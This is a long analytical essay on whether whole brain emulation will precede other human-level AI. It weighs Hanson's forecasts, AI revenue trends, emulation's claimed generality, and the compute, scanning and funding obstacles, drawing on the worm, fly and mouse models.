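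The two companies' combined revenue is about $105 billion a year on the lower OpenAI figure and $135 billion on the higher. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis put the total compensation of US employees, meaning wages and benefits, at roughly $15 trillion in 2024. The revenue is between 0.7 and 0.9 percent of that, so Hanson was right that the share is very low. Even this percentage overstates the share, because the companies sell to the whole world and the comparison counts only American workers.

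He also wrote that it was rising very slowly, but this is no longer true. OpenAI's run rate more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. The table starts from $135 billion and shows how long revenue would take to reach a tenth of US labor compensation, and then all of it, at two constant growth rates, which are assumptions rather than forecasts.

| Growth in AI revenue each year | Years to 10 percent of US labor compensation | Years to parity | Years to parity if compensation also grows 5 percent a year |
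|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 9 | 18 | 22 |
| 3-fold | 2.2 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

Starting from $105 billion adds about a year to the 18 years and a few months to the 4.3 years, so the doubt over OpenAI's latest figure hardly matters. The growth rate matters far more. With compensation held constant, parity would be thirty years away if revenue grew only 17 percent a year, and revenue would have to grow less than 4 percent a year for parity to come as late as 2150. If compensation also rises 5 percent a year, those rates become about 23 percent and 9 percent.

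The fast row is also hard to believe. Tripling every year would take revenue from $135 billion to $3.6 trillion in three years and $10.9 trillion in four. Customers would have to spend an extra $7.3 trillion in that last year, about half of what US employers now pay all their workers. Early growth rates in any industry fall as the industry gets larger. But growth in the slow row is already far below the recent rate, and that row still reaches parity in the 2040s.

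AI could reach parity with American workers' earnings without being human-level, by selling enormous amounts of cheap, narrow work. It could also reach human level while earning little. Hanson told Info-Tech that if the market is left to compete, prices will fall to marginal cost and the leading AI companies will lose their investors' money. If he is right, payments to AI would understate the work it does, and by more as competition improves. Computers now do nearly all the world's arithmetic, which offices once hired people to do, yet people spend a negligible share of income on it. A low share of income going to AI could therefore mean either that AI does little or that it does a lot for almost nothing.

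### Whether the level or the growth of the share matters

People who expect human-level AI sooner focus on growth. A share of 0.9 percent is about seven doublings from 100 percent, so a share that doubles every year can look negligible until shortly before it reaches 100 percent. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* compares AI with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. So far AI has spread faster in nearly every way, and AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer makers' revenue did at the same stage. The essay adds that advanced AI could help with its own adoption by doing the work of the IT departments and security experts that firms once had to hire before they could use computers.

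This is consistent with Hanson's test, which used both the low level and the slow rise. The rise is the more useful of the two if, as he believes, innovation comes in many small steps, because payments for AI should then climb well before it reaches human level. The warning he said to wait for was a high share, and a faster rise would bring that sooner.

Business adoption supports Hanson better than revenue does. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (August 2026) report that the share answering yes to the same question rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that rate, six points a year, the remaining firms would take thirteen years to start. The survey counts a firm in which one person uses a chatbot the same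 as a firm that has rebuilt its business around AI, so it doesn't measure how much firms use AI. Revenue is rising much faster than the number of users, which suggests that existing customers are buying far more. That pattern fits Hanson's picture of a technology that is transforming a few kinds of work, above all software, and leaving most others much as they were.

Hanson has made a prediction that can separate the two views. He told Info-Tech that spending on software will triple, that AI companies will collect 20 percent of the new total, and that this will be about half of their revenue. Their software revenue would then be 60 percent of what the whole software industry earns now, and their total revenue about 1.2 times what it earns now. If software now brings in $1 trillion a year, to take an illustrative figure, AI would earn $1.2 trillion, about nine times the present revenue of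 the two companies and 8 percent of US labor compensation. The comparison is loose because he thought much of the money might go to hardware makers, whose sales are not in the companies' figures.

He described an effect of that size as about as large as the internet's or a bit larger, and just enough to keep the world economy doubling every 20 years, as it has for more than a century. He and his critics therefore both expect several more years of fast growth, but they disagree about where it will stop. Revenue would pass his $1.2 trillion in two years if it tripled each year, and in about eight if it grew 1.3-fold each year. If AI income levels off near that figure and half of it comes from software, his account of the present boom will have held up well. If it grows far larger and comes mostly from work unlike programming, the claim that this is not the last boom will look doubtful long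 before 2150. Hanson said there was a chance that people would make AI much more widely useful this time, but "my bet is no".

Other forecasters also expect a long wait, though much shorter than his. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The experts' median estimate was an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it does come by then, their median year was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, was 2047. The institute used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence: a system better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. So it is reasonable to think that language models still have a long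 way to go.

But multiplying the panel's medians gives roughly a 40 percent chance of human-level AI by 2050, whereas Hanson was pretty sure that it would not come by about 2052. The institute has since written in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Even under the cautious forecasts, emulation would have a few decades to arrive before other human-level AI, compared with more than a century under Hanson's.

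## Whether an emulation would be more general than a language model

Even if language models need decades more work, proponents of emulation still need a reason to expect it to be finished sooner. One reason they give is that an emulation would be general from the day it first worked. A language model's success at programming doesn't guarantee success at running a clinic, so each ability must be demonstrated separately. A person already has the full range of abilities, so a faithful copy of that person would too.

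Hanson comes closest to saying that an emulation would be more general than a language model when he calls ems "an all-or-nothing tech that quite closely substitutes for humans". He was explaining why ems would displace people quickly while other software would do so gradually. In *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he told Klein that his book describes the world that follows if ems are "the first kind of cheap human level AI". In both places he assumes that an em is human-level.

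The argument has three steps:

1. A person can do a certain kind of mental work, or can learn to do it.
2. A faithful emulation responds to every input as that person's brain would.
3. So the emulation can do that work, or can learn to do it.

The logic is sound, but it applies to one person, and nobody can do nearly all the mental work that humans do. An accountant's em could keep books but could not design a bridge. To reach human-level AI, a company would have to scan people from every occupation or let its ems learn new occupations. Learning therefore matters more to the argument than the phrase "general by construction" suggests.

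Some people go further and deny that language models are progress toward general AI. A commenter on the review *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* called them an "impressive-looking toy" that predicts the next words but cannot reason or set goals, and so scored the question of whether AI or ems would come first as a draw. The commenter was not defending emulation, and thought the only way to reach general AI was to write algorithms by hand from insights into intelligence, the approach Hanson had guessed would lose to emulation. The reviewer replied with some sympathy, doubting that models trained mainly to predict words would get there, but thought that some of the wider progress in neural networks was an important step toward humanlike intelligence. The claim that these models cannot reason has become harder to maintain now that they finish long programming projects.

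### What generality would consist of

The gap between ems and language models looks widest in learning on the job. A faithful em would learn as its original does, and would age as well. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes Hanson's scenario, in which ems that run faster also age faster mentally, and an em too inflexible to support itself faces erasure unless its savings can pay for a slow, cheap retirement. Developers release a trained language model with its internal numbers fixed. The model can read a customer's documents and keep notes for itself, but doing the customer's work does not change those numbers unless the developer trains it again.

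People can also work for months on a single project, so a faithful em could too. The longest time horizon METR has reported for a language model is 16 hours or more, and the model succeeds at tasks of that length only half the time. An employer would expect a competent person to finish a two-day task much more often. A faithful em would make mistakes as often as the person does, though its owner could avoid some of the person's bad days by starting each job from a rested copy.

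Language models, however, have the advantage in breadth. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI went from below a child's ability to an expert's in many subjects in only a few years, and no human is an expert in so many. An em would start with one person's knowledge. It might be able to learn the rest, but at first it would know less law and chemistry and fewer languages than a language model.

Hanson wrote that a world of ems would contain "much more of what most of us would count as human value" than one run by other AI. That is a reason to hope ems come first, but not a reason to think they are more general, because human-level AI is judged by the work a system can do. Human motives could even get in the way of that work, since an em might resent its employer or refuse a job. Language models, trained on so much human writing, can discuss human values in great detail, but this doesn't show that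 they have human motives.

A faithful em would be better than a 2026 language model at learning and at long independent work, and probably more dependable. The argument is persuasive because most jobs require these abilities. But all three depend on the em staying faithful over days and months, and the first emulations may stay faithful only for much shorter periods.

### What a faithful emulation has to include

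Max Schons, who led a 2025 report on the state of brain emulation, listed the parts an emulation would need in his essay for Asimov Press. It would need a wiring diagram of the neurons, models of some other cell types and of chemical influences such as hormones, and an accurate model of the resulting activity. It would also need plasticity, the changes in neurons and their connections through which a brain learns. No existing model has all of these.

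The best models of small brains cannot do everything the animals can. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a model with the exact wiring of all 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. The researchers silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere. When they sent simulated sugar signals to the model's taste neurons, the resulting activity resembled recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model reproduced acts of feeding and grooming but could not fly, socialize or learn.

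A memo that circulated in 2026, about what emulation could contribute while advanced AI is arriving, explains why learning may come last. Its author sorts the brain's processes by how long they take:

| Process | Time it takes | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron responds to its inputs | Milliseconds | Perception, thought, speech from moment to moment |
| Connections briefly strengthen or weaken | Up to a few seconds | Part of what keeps a train of thought going |
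| Connections change more lastingly | Minutes to hours | New memories and skills |
| Connections form and disappear | Days to weeks | Long-term change in the wiring itself |

The author considers the millisecond processes probably tractable, because biologists have known and tested the equations for decades. The slower processes are the "critical uncertainty". They depend on more complicated chemistry, including making new proteins, and are hard to observe. Measuring how a particular synapse, the junction between two neurons, changes over a day requires looking at it at least twice, but the microscopes with enough resolution to show it in detail work on dead tissue, so researchers can look only once.

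One way around this is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and kill them at different moments to see what had changed. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what the task requires. The other way is to simulate the chemistry, which is currently far more expensive. The memo cites a simulation of one chemical pathway in one dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron where a synapse usually sits. Simulating ten seconds took about 2,400 hours of processor time, so running this simulation in real time would take about 860,000 processor cores.

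A proponent can answer that scientists need to solve this only once. People seem to differ mostly in their wiring, and the rules by which neurons change are largely shared, so rules learned from cells in dishes could be used for every later em.

It is harder to say how exact the rules need to be. The memo's author argues that learning is sensitive to small chemical changes: benzodiazepine tranquilizers and lost sleep impair memory formation, and antidepressants alter emotional responses. An em with slightly wrong rules might be like its original on a long course of some drug. That would be a serious failure for someone hoping to survive as an upload, but a much smaller problem for the emulation-first forecast, since people on antidepressants hold down jobs. The comparison may understate the problem, though, because a drug shifts one part of a working system, whereas engineers who guess at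 missing rules could put an emulation into states that no living brain can enter.

A deeper doubt is how much detail an emulation needs. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, from an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports that the physicist Richard Jones thinks the simulation would have to go down to the level of molecules, and that he considers the project infeasible for that reason. If he is right, the simpler neuron models now in use will not produce a faithful emulation, however fast they run.

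### An emulation that cannot learn

A frozen emulation reproduces how neurons respond to signals but not plasticity. Most demonstrations so far have been of this kind, and most estimates of what human emulation would need are for this kind too. A frozen emulation would not form new memories, though according to the memo it might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes.

The comparison with language models is weaker if the emulation is frozen. Critics usually complain that a language model stops learning when its training ends and starts every job with no memory of earlier ones. A frozen emulation would have the same defect, and perhaps a worse one. A language model can take in hundreds of thousands of words at once and keep them available while it works. A frozen emulation could consult notes, but it would have to read them at roughly a person's pace and would start to forget the first page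 while reading the tenth.

Patients with severe amnesia give some idea of what a frozen em could still do. Henry Molaison, known as H.M., had most of his hippocampus surgically removed on both sides in 1953. He could still converse and do well on intelligence tests, but he could not remember new events or look after himself. He was better off than a frozen em would be, because the rest of his brain could still change, and he learned some new manual skills with practice.

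The owner of a frozen em could make some use of it by restoring it to a saved state before every question. It would then answer short requests, much as chatbots did when people first used them. It would compete with language models on the kind of task they do best, though it would know far less than they do.

The first emulations may not be copies of particular people either. Schons expects that nobody will be able to collect enough data from one person, so researchers will combine data from many people and the first emulations will be generic. The first step of the three-step argument would then fail, because it depends on a real accountant who can do accounts, and a composite of many brains does not correspond to any such person. What a person has learned is presumably stored in particular connections, which differ from one brain to the next, so a composite might have the general layout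 of a human brain but none of the knowledge or skills that people learn. It would have to learn them itself, which would require plasticity.

### What an emulation would cost to run

The 2026 memo estimates that if researchers solved all of this and built a complete em, running it would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and take 10,000 to 40,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, an AI processor released in 2022. The author calls these estimates rough. Claude, Anthropic's language model, drafted most of the appendices containing the detailed arithmetic, but the main steps are simple enough to check.

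A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it could simulate the brain with perhaps 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second, which a few thousand chips could do. The most obvious method, updating every synapse 10,000 times a second, would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second, or the full capacity of some 200,000 chips. Moving the data in and out of memory that often would take several times more chips. Neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so nearly all of those updates would happen when no signal had arrived.

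The remaining requirement is storage, since the chips have to hold the state of all 170 trillion synapses whether or not they are active. At about 20 bytes per synapse, including the values needed for learning, that takes 3.5 million gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the data would fill roughly 40,000 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, renting them costs $80,000 an hour. The cheaper estimates come from pruning, or leaving out the weakest synapses to save space.

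| Assumption | Memory needed | Chips | Cost per hour | Multiple of a $200-an-hour professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning, learning values at higher precision | 4.5 petabytes | 56,000 | $112,000 | 560 |
| No pruning | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 | 400 |
| Moderate pruning | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 | 200 |
| Aggressive pruning | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 | 100 |

The top row follows from a caveat in the memo's appendix, that the values used for learning may need to be stored more precisely than the main estimate allows. So the highest published figure is not really a worst case. Nobody has tested pruning on a realistic brain simulation, and the weak synapses pruning removes may include some that learning would later strengthen. The estimates in the lower half of the range therefore use fewer chips by giving up some of the faithfulness that the argument depends on.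 A frozen em would need fewer chips, around 21,000 without pruning, because it would not have to store the values used for learning.

Schons gives a similar number, about 20,000 chips for a human-scale simulation with the simplest neurons. But the memo took its starting figures from the report he led, so his number does not independently confirm the memo's.

Speed is another weak point in the estimate. The memo estimates that an em could run at up to about five times human speed on this hardware. The closest anyone has come is a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in Shanghai, in which researchers ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips at 1/120 of real speed for about five minutes of brain time. They inferred the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and gave each neuron an average of only 600 synapses, for a total less than a third of the memo's. Reaching five times human speed would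 mean running 600 times faster with more complicated neurons. The Fudan chips were much weaker than an H100, and the program was not built to skip idle synapses, so part of that gap should close easily. Nobody knows how much, because nobody has measured how fast tens of thousands of chips can pass this kind of signal among themselves.

Communication between chips also limits the very fast ems in Hanson's book. In his summary of the book, Hanson says the cost of an em's hardware rises roughly in proportion to its speed over a wide range, so a kilo-em would cost about a thousand times as much as an ordinary one. In the memo's design, all the chips must synchronize the state of the brain every tenth of a millisecond of brain time. At 100 times human speed, each step would have to finish in a millionth of a second, which is about how long a message takes to cross the network and return, and adding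 more chips would not help. But Hanson assumes hardware specialized for emulation, while the memo bases its cost estimate on chips designed for other uses, so his kilo-ems may be possible on machines that nobody has yet designed.

### Whether anyone could afford to hire one

Hanson's forecast of explosive economic growth depends on human-level AI being "as cheap to rent as human workers". He reasons that a factory already produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build, but the economy can't double every few months because factories can't make workers, and people take decades to raise. Human-level AI would remove that limit only if putting it in the new factories cost less than hiring people.

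At $40,000 an hour, an em working a 2,000-hour year would cost $80 million. The price would have to fall 200-fold to match a professional who costs $200 an hour, and 800-fold to match a more typical worker at $50. If the em could run at five times human speed, the required reductions would be 40-fold and 160-fold.

These are 2026 prices, however, and nobody expects a human em soon. If hardware costs halved every two and a half years, which may be too hopeful for memory, a 200-fold fall would take about 19 years and an 800-fold fall about 24. Costs would then have fallen that far between 2045 and 2050, which is when even optimists think the first human emulation might appear. High running costs in 2026 are therefore a weaker objection to Hanson's scenario than they seem.

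They are a stronger objection when the rival is other AI, which would use the same cheaper hardware. The memo estimates that the 20,000 chips needed for one em could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model, at 8 to 16 chips each. Future models may be much larger, but even at 100 chips each, the same hardware could run 200 copies. The memo forecasts 40 million H100-class chips in the world at the end of 2026, which together could run about 2,000 ems.

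Proponents can hope to save computation by matching the brain's work instead of copying its parts. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that this would take about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Eight H100s could do that for about $16 an hour, less than most workers cost. Developers could get some of that saving through distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. The memo's author thinks this could work for the next few seconds of a person's behavior but doubts that it would for months of it. Even if it worked, the argument would lose its main advantage, because a network trained to imitate Steve's answers is no longer Steve's brain running on a computer. Developers would have to test whether it can still do his job, as they would with a language model.

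The general-by-construction argument holds for a complete emulation of a particular person, one that learns as the person would. Such an em could do the person's job by the definition of "faithful", so nobody would need a benchmark to know it. But the definition doesn't tell us when such an em will exist, and other AI could learn to do the work first. The early emulations that researchers now expect would be frozen or nearly so, generic, and very expensive for what they could do. Their makers would have to demonstrate each ability separately, starting with basic ones such as remembering the previous hour.

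## Why emulation stalled and whether the obstacle is money

Emulation may still be on the schedule forecast for it, even though it looks stalled beside language models. The most detailed schedule is in Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each unknown, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to show how widely the results vary.

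### What Sandberg expected

Sandberg assumed that emulation requires enough affordable computing power, a way to scan a whole human brain in enough detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. In each run, the program picked a date for each of the three and used the latest as the date emulation arrived.

For computing power, the program picked the level of detail a simulation would need, a computer budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for the price of computing that eventually levels off. For scanning and neuroscience, it picked a year within the next 30 when large-scale research would begin. Scanning then took about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten. The time for neuroscience had a standard deviation of 30 years, because Sandberg thought nobody could tell how hard it would be to interpret a scan until much of the work was done.

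He ran the model 100,000 times. In the runs where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, the middle half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4 percent were before 2040. In a fifth of all runs, emulation never arrived because computers never became powerful enough. Counting those runs, the chance that emulation has arrived does not reach 50 percent until about 2070. With an older set of data on computer prices, the median for successful runs was earlier, at 2059, but half of all runs failed for lack of computing power.

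Sandberg told readers to take the dates "with a great deal of salt", since the model mostly combines his own guesses. Still, emulation is not late by those guesses. If every starting year from 2014 to 2044 was equally likely, large-scale research had not begun by 2026 in 60 percent of the runs. Hanson's 2008 range also does not begin until 2028. The absence of a human emulation in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against either man's dates. It matters for the claim that emulation would come first, because other AI has advanced much faster than Hanson expected.

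The hardware part of the model has held up less well. Computing power was the last requirement to arrive in 56 percent of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. Sandberg pointed out that if hardware were the obstacle, there would be plenty of warning, because emulations of small animals would work years before anyone could run a human one. Ordinary computers can now run models the size of a worm's or a fly's brain, yet nobody has a faithful emulation of either animal. Researchers currently lack data and understanding. Sandberg thought that in such a case a breakthrough could come suddenly, after a long period without progress visible to outsiders. Defenders can fairly say that a lack of visible progress doesn't mean the field is dead, but the same reasoning gives them no grounds for expecting the breakthrough in any particular decade.

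### How far the animal models have got

To emulate a brain, researchers need both a wiring map and recordings from the living animal, ideally from the same individual, because a map alone doesn't show how strongly each connection acts. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed how much of both kinds of data researchers have.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped down to synapses | Most neurons recorded at once |
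|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten individuals | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking unfinished | Up to about 80 percent |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | Most of the brain, but without telling every neuron apart |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimeter, about 0.2 percent of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimeter, less than 0.0001 percent of the brain | About 100 with one probe |

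The worm is the most awkward case for defenders of emulation. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, and a laptop can run a model of its nervous system. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a virtual worm that crawls, but signals passed only from the model neurons to the body, not back. BAAIWorm, from 2024, added the missing feedback. Its virtual worm zigzags toward an attractive chemical as a real one does, using 136 of the worm's 300 neurons. It has no other behaviors and cannot learn. The 2026 memo on emulation and advanced AI still ranked it as the most advanced simulation of a whole organism.

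The worm's wiring explained less than people had hoped. One group activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not follow the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. As many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections also differ between worms. Researchers have directly measured the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's neurons, so modelers have to estimate the rest.

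Another group ignored the biology and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 time steps, or at most about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues report that extending them to 180 steps would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

The 2024 fruit fly model did better with less fitting. Given the wiring, its builders had only one number to adjust, the strength of a synapse, which they set to the same value everywhere. The model made 164 experimental predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, and 91 percent were correct. But its neurons stay silent until stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active, and it leaves out direct electrical connections between cells and most chemical modulation. Other groups have built virtual fly bodies that walk and fly convincingly, but these are controlled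 mostly by artificial neural networks trained for the purpose.

The next test will probably use a zebrafish. Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia Research Campus recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva for two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, then imaged its brain under an electron microscope. Asimov Press reported that they expected to finish the wiring map in 2026. The map would let modelers check, neuron by neuron, how well a vertebrate's wiring predicts its brain activity.

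Researchers have modeled only parts of the mouse brain. The Allen Institute for Brain Science modeled a column of visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons and matched average firing rates and the neurons' preferences for lines at different angles. A later study found that the model did not match another kind of recording until its makers adjusted the connections. Large simulations have shown that supercomputers can hold as many simplified neurons as a human brain has, but nobody has the wiring data needed to connect them as they are in a human brain.

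### What it would take to scan one human brain

Scanning is the part of brain emulation whose cost people can estimate best. It would use the slicing, imaging and tracing that Bostrom described. To show individual synapses, the images must resolve details of about 15 nanometers (millionths of a millimeter).

An electron microscope can do this with slices about 30 nanometers thick. A brain of 1,200 cubic centimeters cut that thin would cover 40,000 square meters. The 2026 memo's estimate of 30 to 40 million slices implies that each would be a little over 3 centimeters across. Experts usually count the images in voxels (three-dimensional pixels), and this brain would fill about 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels measuring 10 nanometers on a side. The fastest machines record up to 200 million voxels a second, so a single machine would need about 190,000 years. Zanichelli and colleagues give a similar figure,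 30,000 microscopes working for ten years.

Expansion microscopy soaks brain tissue in a gel that swells and pulls the tissue's parts far enough apart for an ordinary light microscope to see them. At 16-fold expansion, a one-millimeter cube grows to 16 millimeters on a side, and a whole human brain would fill about 5 cubic meters. A group using this method imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that rate, a human brain would take about 900,000 machine-years. Another type of light microscope records voxels 56 times as fast, which would cut the time to 16,000 machine-years. But it has worked only at a much coarser resolution, and nobody has yet combined its speed with 16-fold expansion.

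| Method | Machine-years for one human brain | Approximate cost of the microscopes | What people have done with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 to 300,000 | $100 billion | 1 cubic millimeter of human cortex |
| Expansion, ordinary light microscope | 900,000 | $35 billion to $90 billion if each lasts five years | 0.001 cubic millimeter of mouse cortex |
| Expansion, fast light microscope | 16,000 | $3 billion to $4 billion for a one-year scan, under $1 billion for a five-year scan | Whole mouse brains, but too coarsely to trace every neuron |

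The memo gives the figure for electron microscopes, and the others follow from its prices of $200,000 to $500,000 for an ordinary microscope and $175,000 to $250,000 for a fast one. Expansion also lets antibodies mark particular proteins, such as the receptors at a synapse, which look alike under an electron microscope, though each extra round of marking adds imaging time. The laboratory work is large but not outlandish, since 1,000 to 2,000 people could prepare the 1.2 million one-millimeter blocks in a year, at 1.5 to 2.5 hours of handling per block.

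Tracing the neurons used to look like a bigger obstacle than scanning. Software makes mistakes, such as joining two neurons or breaking one in half, that people have to find and correct. In the human sample, correction took experts more than 3.5 hours per neuron, and they had corrected only 104 neurons when the data came out. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a program that rejects tracings that don't look like real neurons, and Asimov Press says it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. The same reduction for a human brain would still leave almost 4 billion hours, or nearly 2 million people working for a year. For the entire map to cost $1 billion, each neuron could cost only about one cent, which pays for roughly one second of a person's time, so software would have to do practically all of the checking.

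The images would take up 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. The best compression shrinks such files 128-fold, and storing the compressed images at $20 per terabyte per month would cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year.

More money also can't remove the risk of missing something in the scan. Scanning destroys the brain, so if the team later learns that a molecule it did not mark affects how neurons behave, it cannot go back and look for it. Any sensible project would map and emulate at least one mouse first, and probably several.

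### The case that emulation was starved

Defenders can argue that emulation has made slow progress because hardly anyone has paid for it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and fewer than 5,000 even counting overlapping work in neuroscience, hardware and software. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, nobody had taken stock of the field at this scale for almost 20 years. The 2026 memo gives a guess of low tens of millions of dollars a year for spending on emulation itself. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026) reports planned capital spending for one year that is over ten thousand times as much, though not all of it is for AI and much of it will serve customers instead of research.

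Costs have also fallen quickly given how little money the field has. Mapping the first worm cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's dollars, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading it another $7 billion to $21 billion. In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons now thinks both steps together might take five years and $100 million. He expects that another $100 million or so could produce a well-tested emulation of an animal with under a million neurons, such as a fly or a larval fish, within three to eight years. That is a small sum by the standards of AI companies, but nobody has provided it.

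Funding has been unreliable as well as small. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health started a $150 million program to develop ways of mapping connections across whole brains. One of its largest projects, a $33 million Harvard-led effort to map 10 cubic millimeters of mouse hippocampus, seems to have lost support when the agency's priorities changed in early 2025, although the technical work continues.

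So money is probably the main obstacle to scanning, but it is less clearly the obstacle elsewhere. To set the properties of each neuron in a model, researchers would like to record every neuron in a living brain, but they can't do this in mammals. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can follow individual cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimeters. Recording all 70 million of a mouse's neurons 200 times a second would produce 14 billion measurements a second. The largest recording so far covers a million neurons twice a second, a rate 7,000 times lower. Zanichelli and colleagues think complete recordings of the human brain at this resolution will always be out of reach.

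They propose to get around the problem by learning, in small animals, how to predict a neuron's activity from its shape, connections and molecules, then applying the same rules to larger brains that nobody can record in full. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored, and thinks studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show what data it requires. The argument that emulation stalled for lack of money is reasonable here but incomplete, because funded studies might show that the approach doesn't work.

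At the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort with its own supercomputer, spending on simulation got ahead of data. Its largest recent model contains 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex with 14.2 billion synapses. The project started before large wiring maps existed, so its software estimated the connections by placing synapses where the branches of two neurons came close, then removing enough to match measured densities. Critics objected that the result was realistic only in a statistical sense. The model reproduces some of the activity seen in living animals, but many settings of the neurons could produce the same activity, so the match doesn't show that the model works as a rat's brain does.

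At first, more money would have helped worm emulation less than one might think. Researchers first used light to switch worm neurons on and off in 2005, and expansion microscopy dates from 2015. A rich funder in 1990 could have paid people to invent these tools sooner, but could not have bought them. Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, has said that worm research needs an institute that brings all the specialists together. No one has founded one, so work on the worm has not yet settled whether a lack of money or a lack of understanding is the greater obstacle.

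### Why the money went elsewhere

The forecast is about which technology will arrive first, not which would arrive first if both received equal funding. Hanson, who is an economist, therefore has to include a guess about which one people will pay to develop. If emulation stays severely underfunded, other AI will probably arrive first.

Investors also have reasons to fund language models rather than emulation. A language model that can do a tenth of someone's job is already worth paying for, and the revenue helps to fund the next model. A partly finished emulation is worth nearly nothing to an employer. A fly emulation would interest biologists, and a mouse emulation might replace some drug experiments, but an emulation could do paid human work only near the end of the project, after tens of billions of dollars had been spent. Emulation's supporters seem to accept that they need results before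 they can raise that much money. Zanichelli and colleagues write that validated emulations of small animals will be important for justifying the investment that mammals need, and that a mouse emulation is likely to trigger massive investment in human emulation.

The funding gap is weak evidence that emulation is infeasible. Private investors avoid projects that take decades or whose benefits go mostly to science. AI developers also had a head start, because the text they needed was already online and the chips they needed were already being sold for video games. With the same luck, emulation might have advanced further. But the gap is strong evidence about which would arrive first, so the defense that emulation was "starved, not refuted" addresses only doubts about its feasibility.

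Schons's dates already assume the money will come. In the Asimov Press essay, he suggests a first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and makes them conditional on success with a smaller brain. He says the mouse could take ten years longer, the human 20 to 50 years longer, and costs could be up to ten times as high. He thinks the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion at present prices, so his budget depends on prices continuing to fall.

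The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel put artificial general intelligence at 2050 if it comes this century. Sandberg's median of 2064 for emulation is a fairer comparison than the late 2040s, because the late 2040s is an optimistic date for emulation and the panel's date is a middling one for AI.

### Whether AI can speed emulation up

AI has already sped up emulation research. Correcting the 2020 map of half of a fly's central brain, with about 22,000 neurons, took an estimated 50 to 100 years of labor. A few years later, with better software, correcting a map of a whole fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons, took 33 years of labor. If AI can speed up the rest of the work as it did the tracing of neurons, emulation might catch up with other approaches to human-level AI.

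According to Foresight Institute's *AGI Risks & WBE Opportunities @ WBE Workshop 2023*, Robert McIntyre, co-founder of the brain-preservation company Nectome, discussed uploading a human brain within five years. He thought a scan showing every synapse was feasible within a year for under $100 million. Since transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, had learned human language, he expected that they could also learn to interpret the structure of a brain. For plasticity, he suggested developing transformers that can take in unlimited context.

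By the figures above, finishing the scan in a year would take 16,000 machines, even with the fast light microscopes. Dividing $100 million among them would leave about $6,000 for each and nothing for staff or storage, and such a machine now costs at least $175,000. McIntyre would need a method roughly 30 times cheaper than the cheapest one on paper. He also wanted to experiment on simpler brains first, and three years later nobody has finished that stage.

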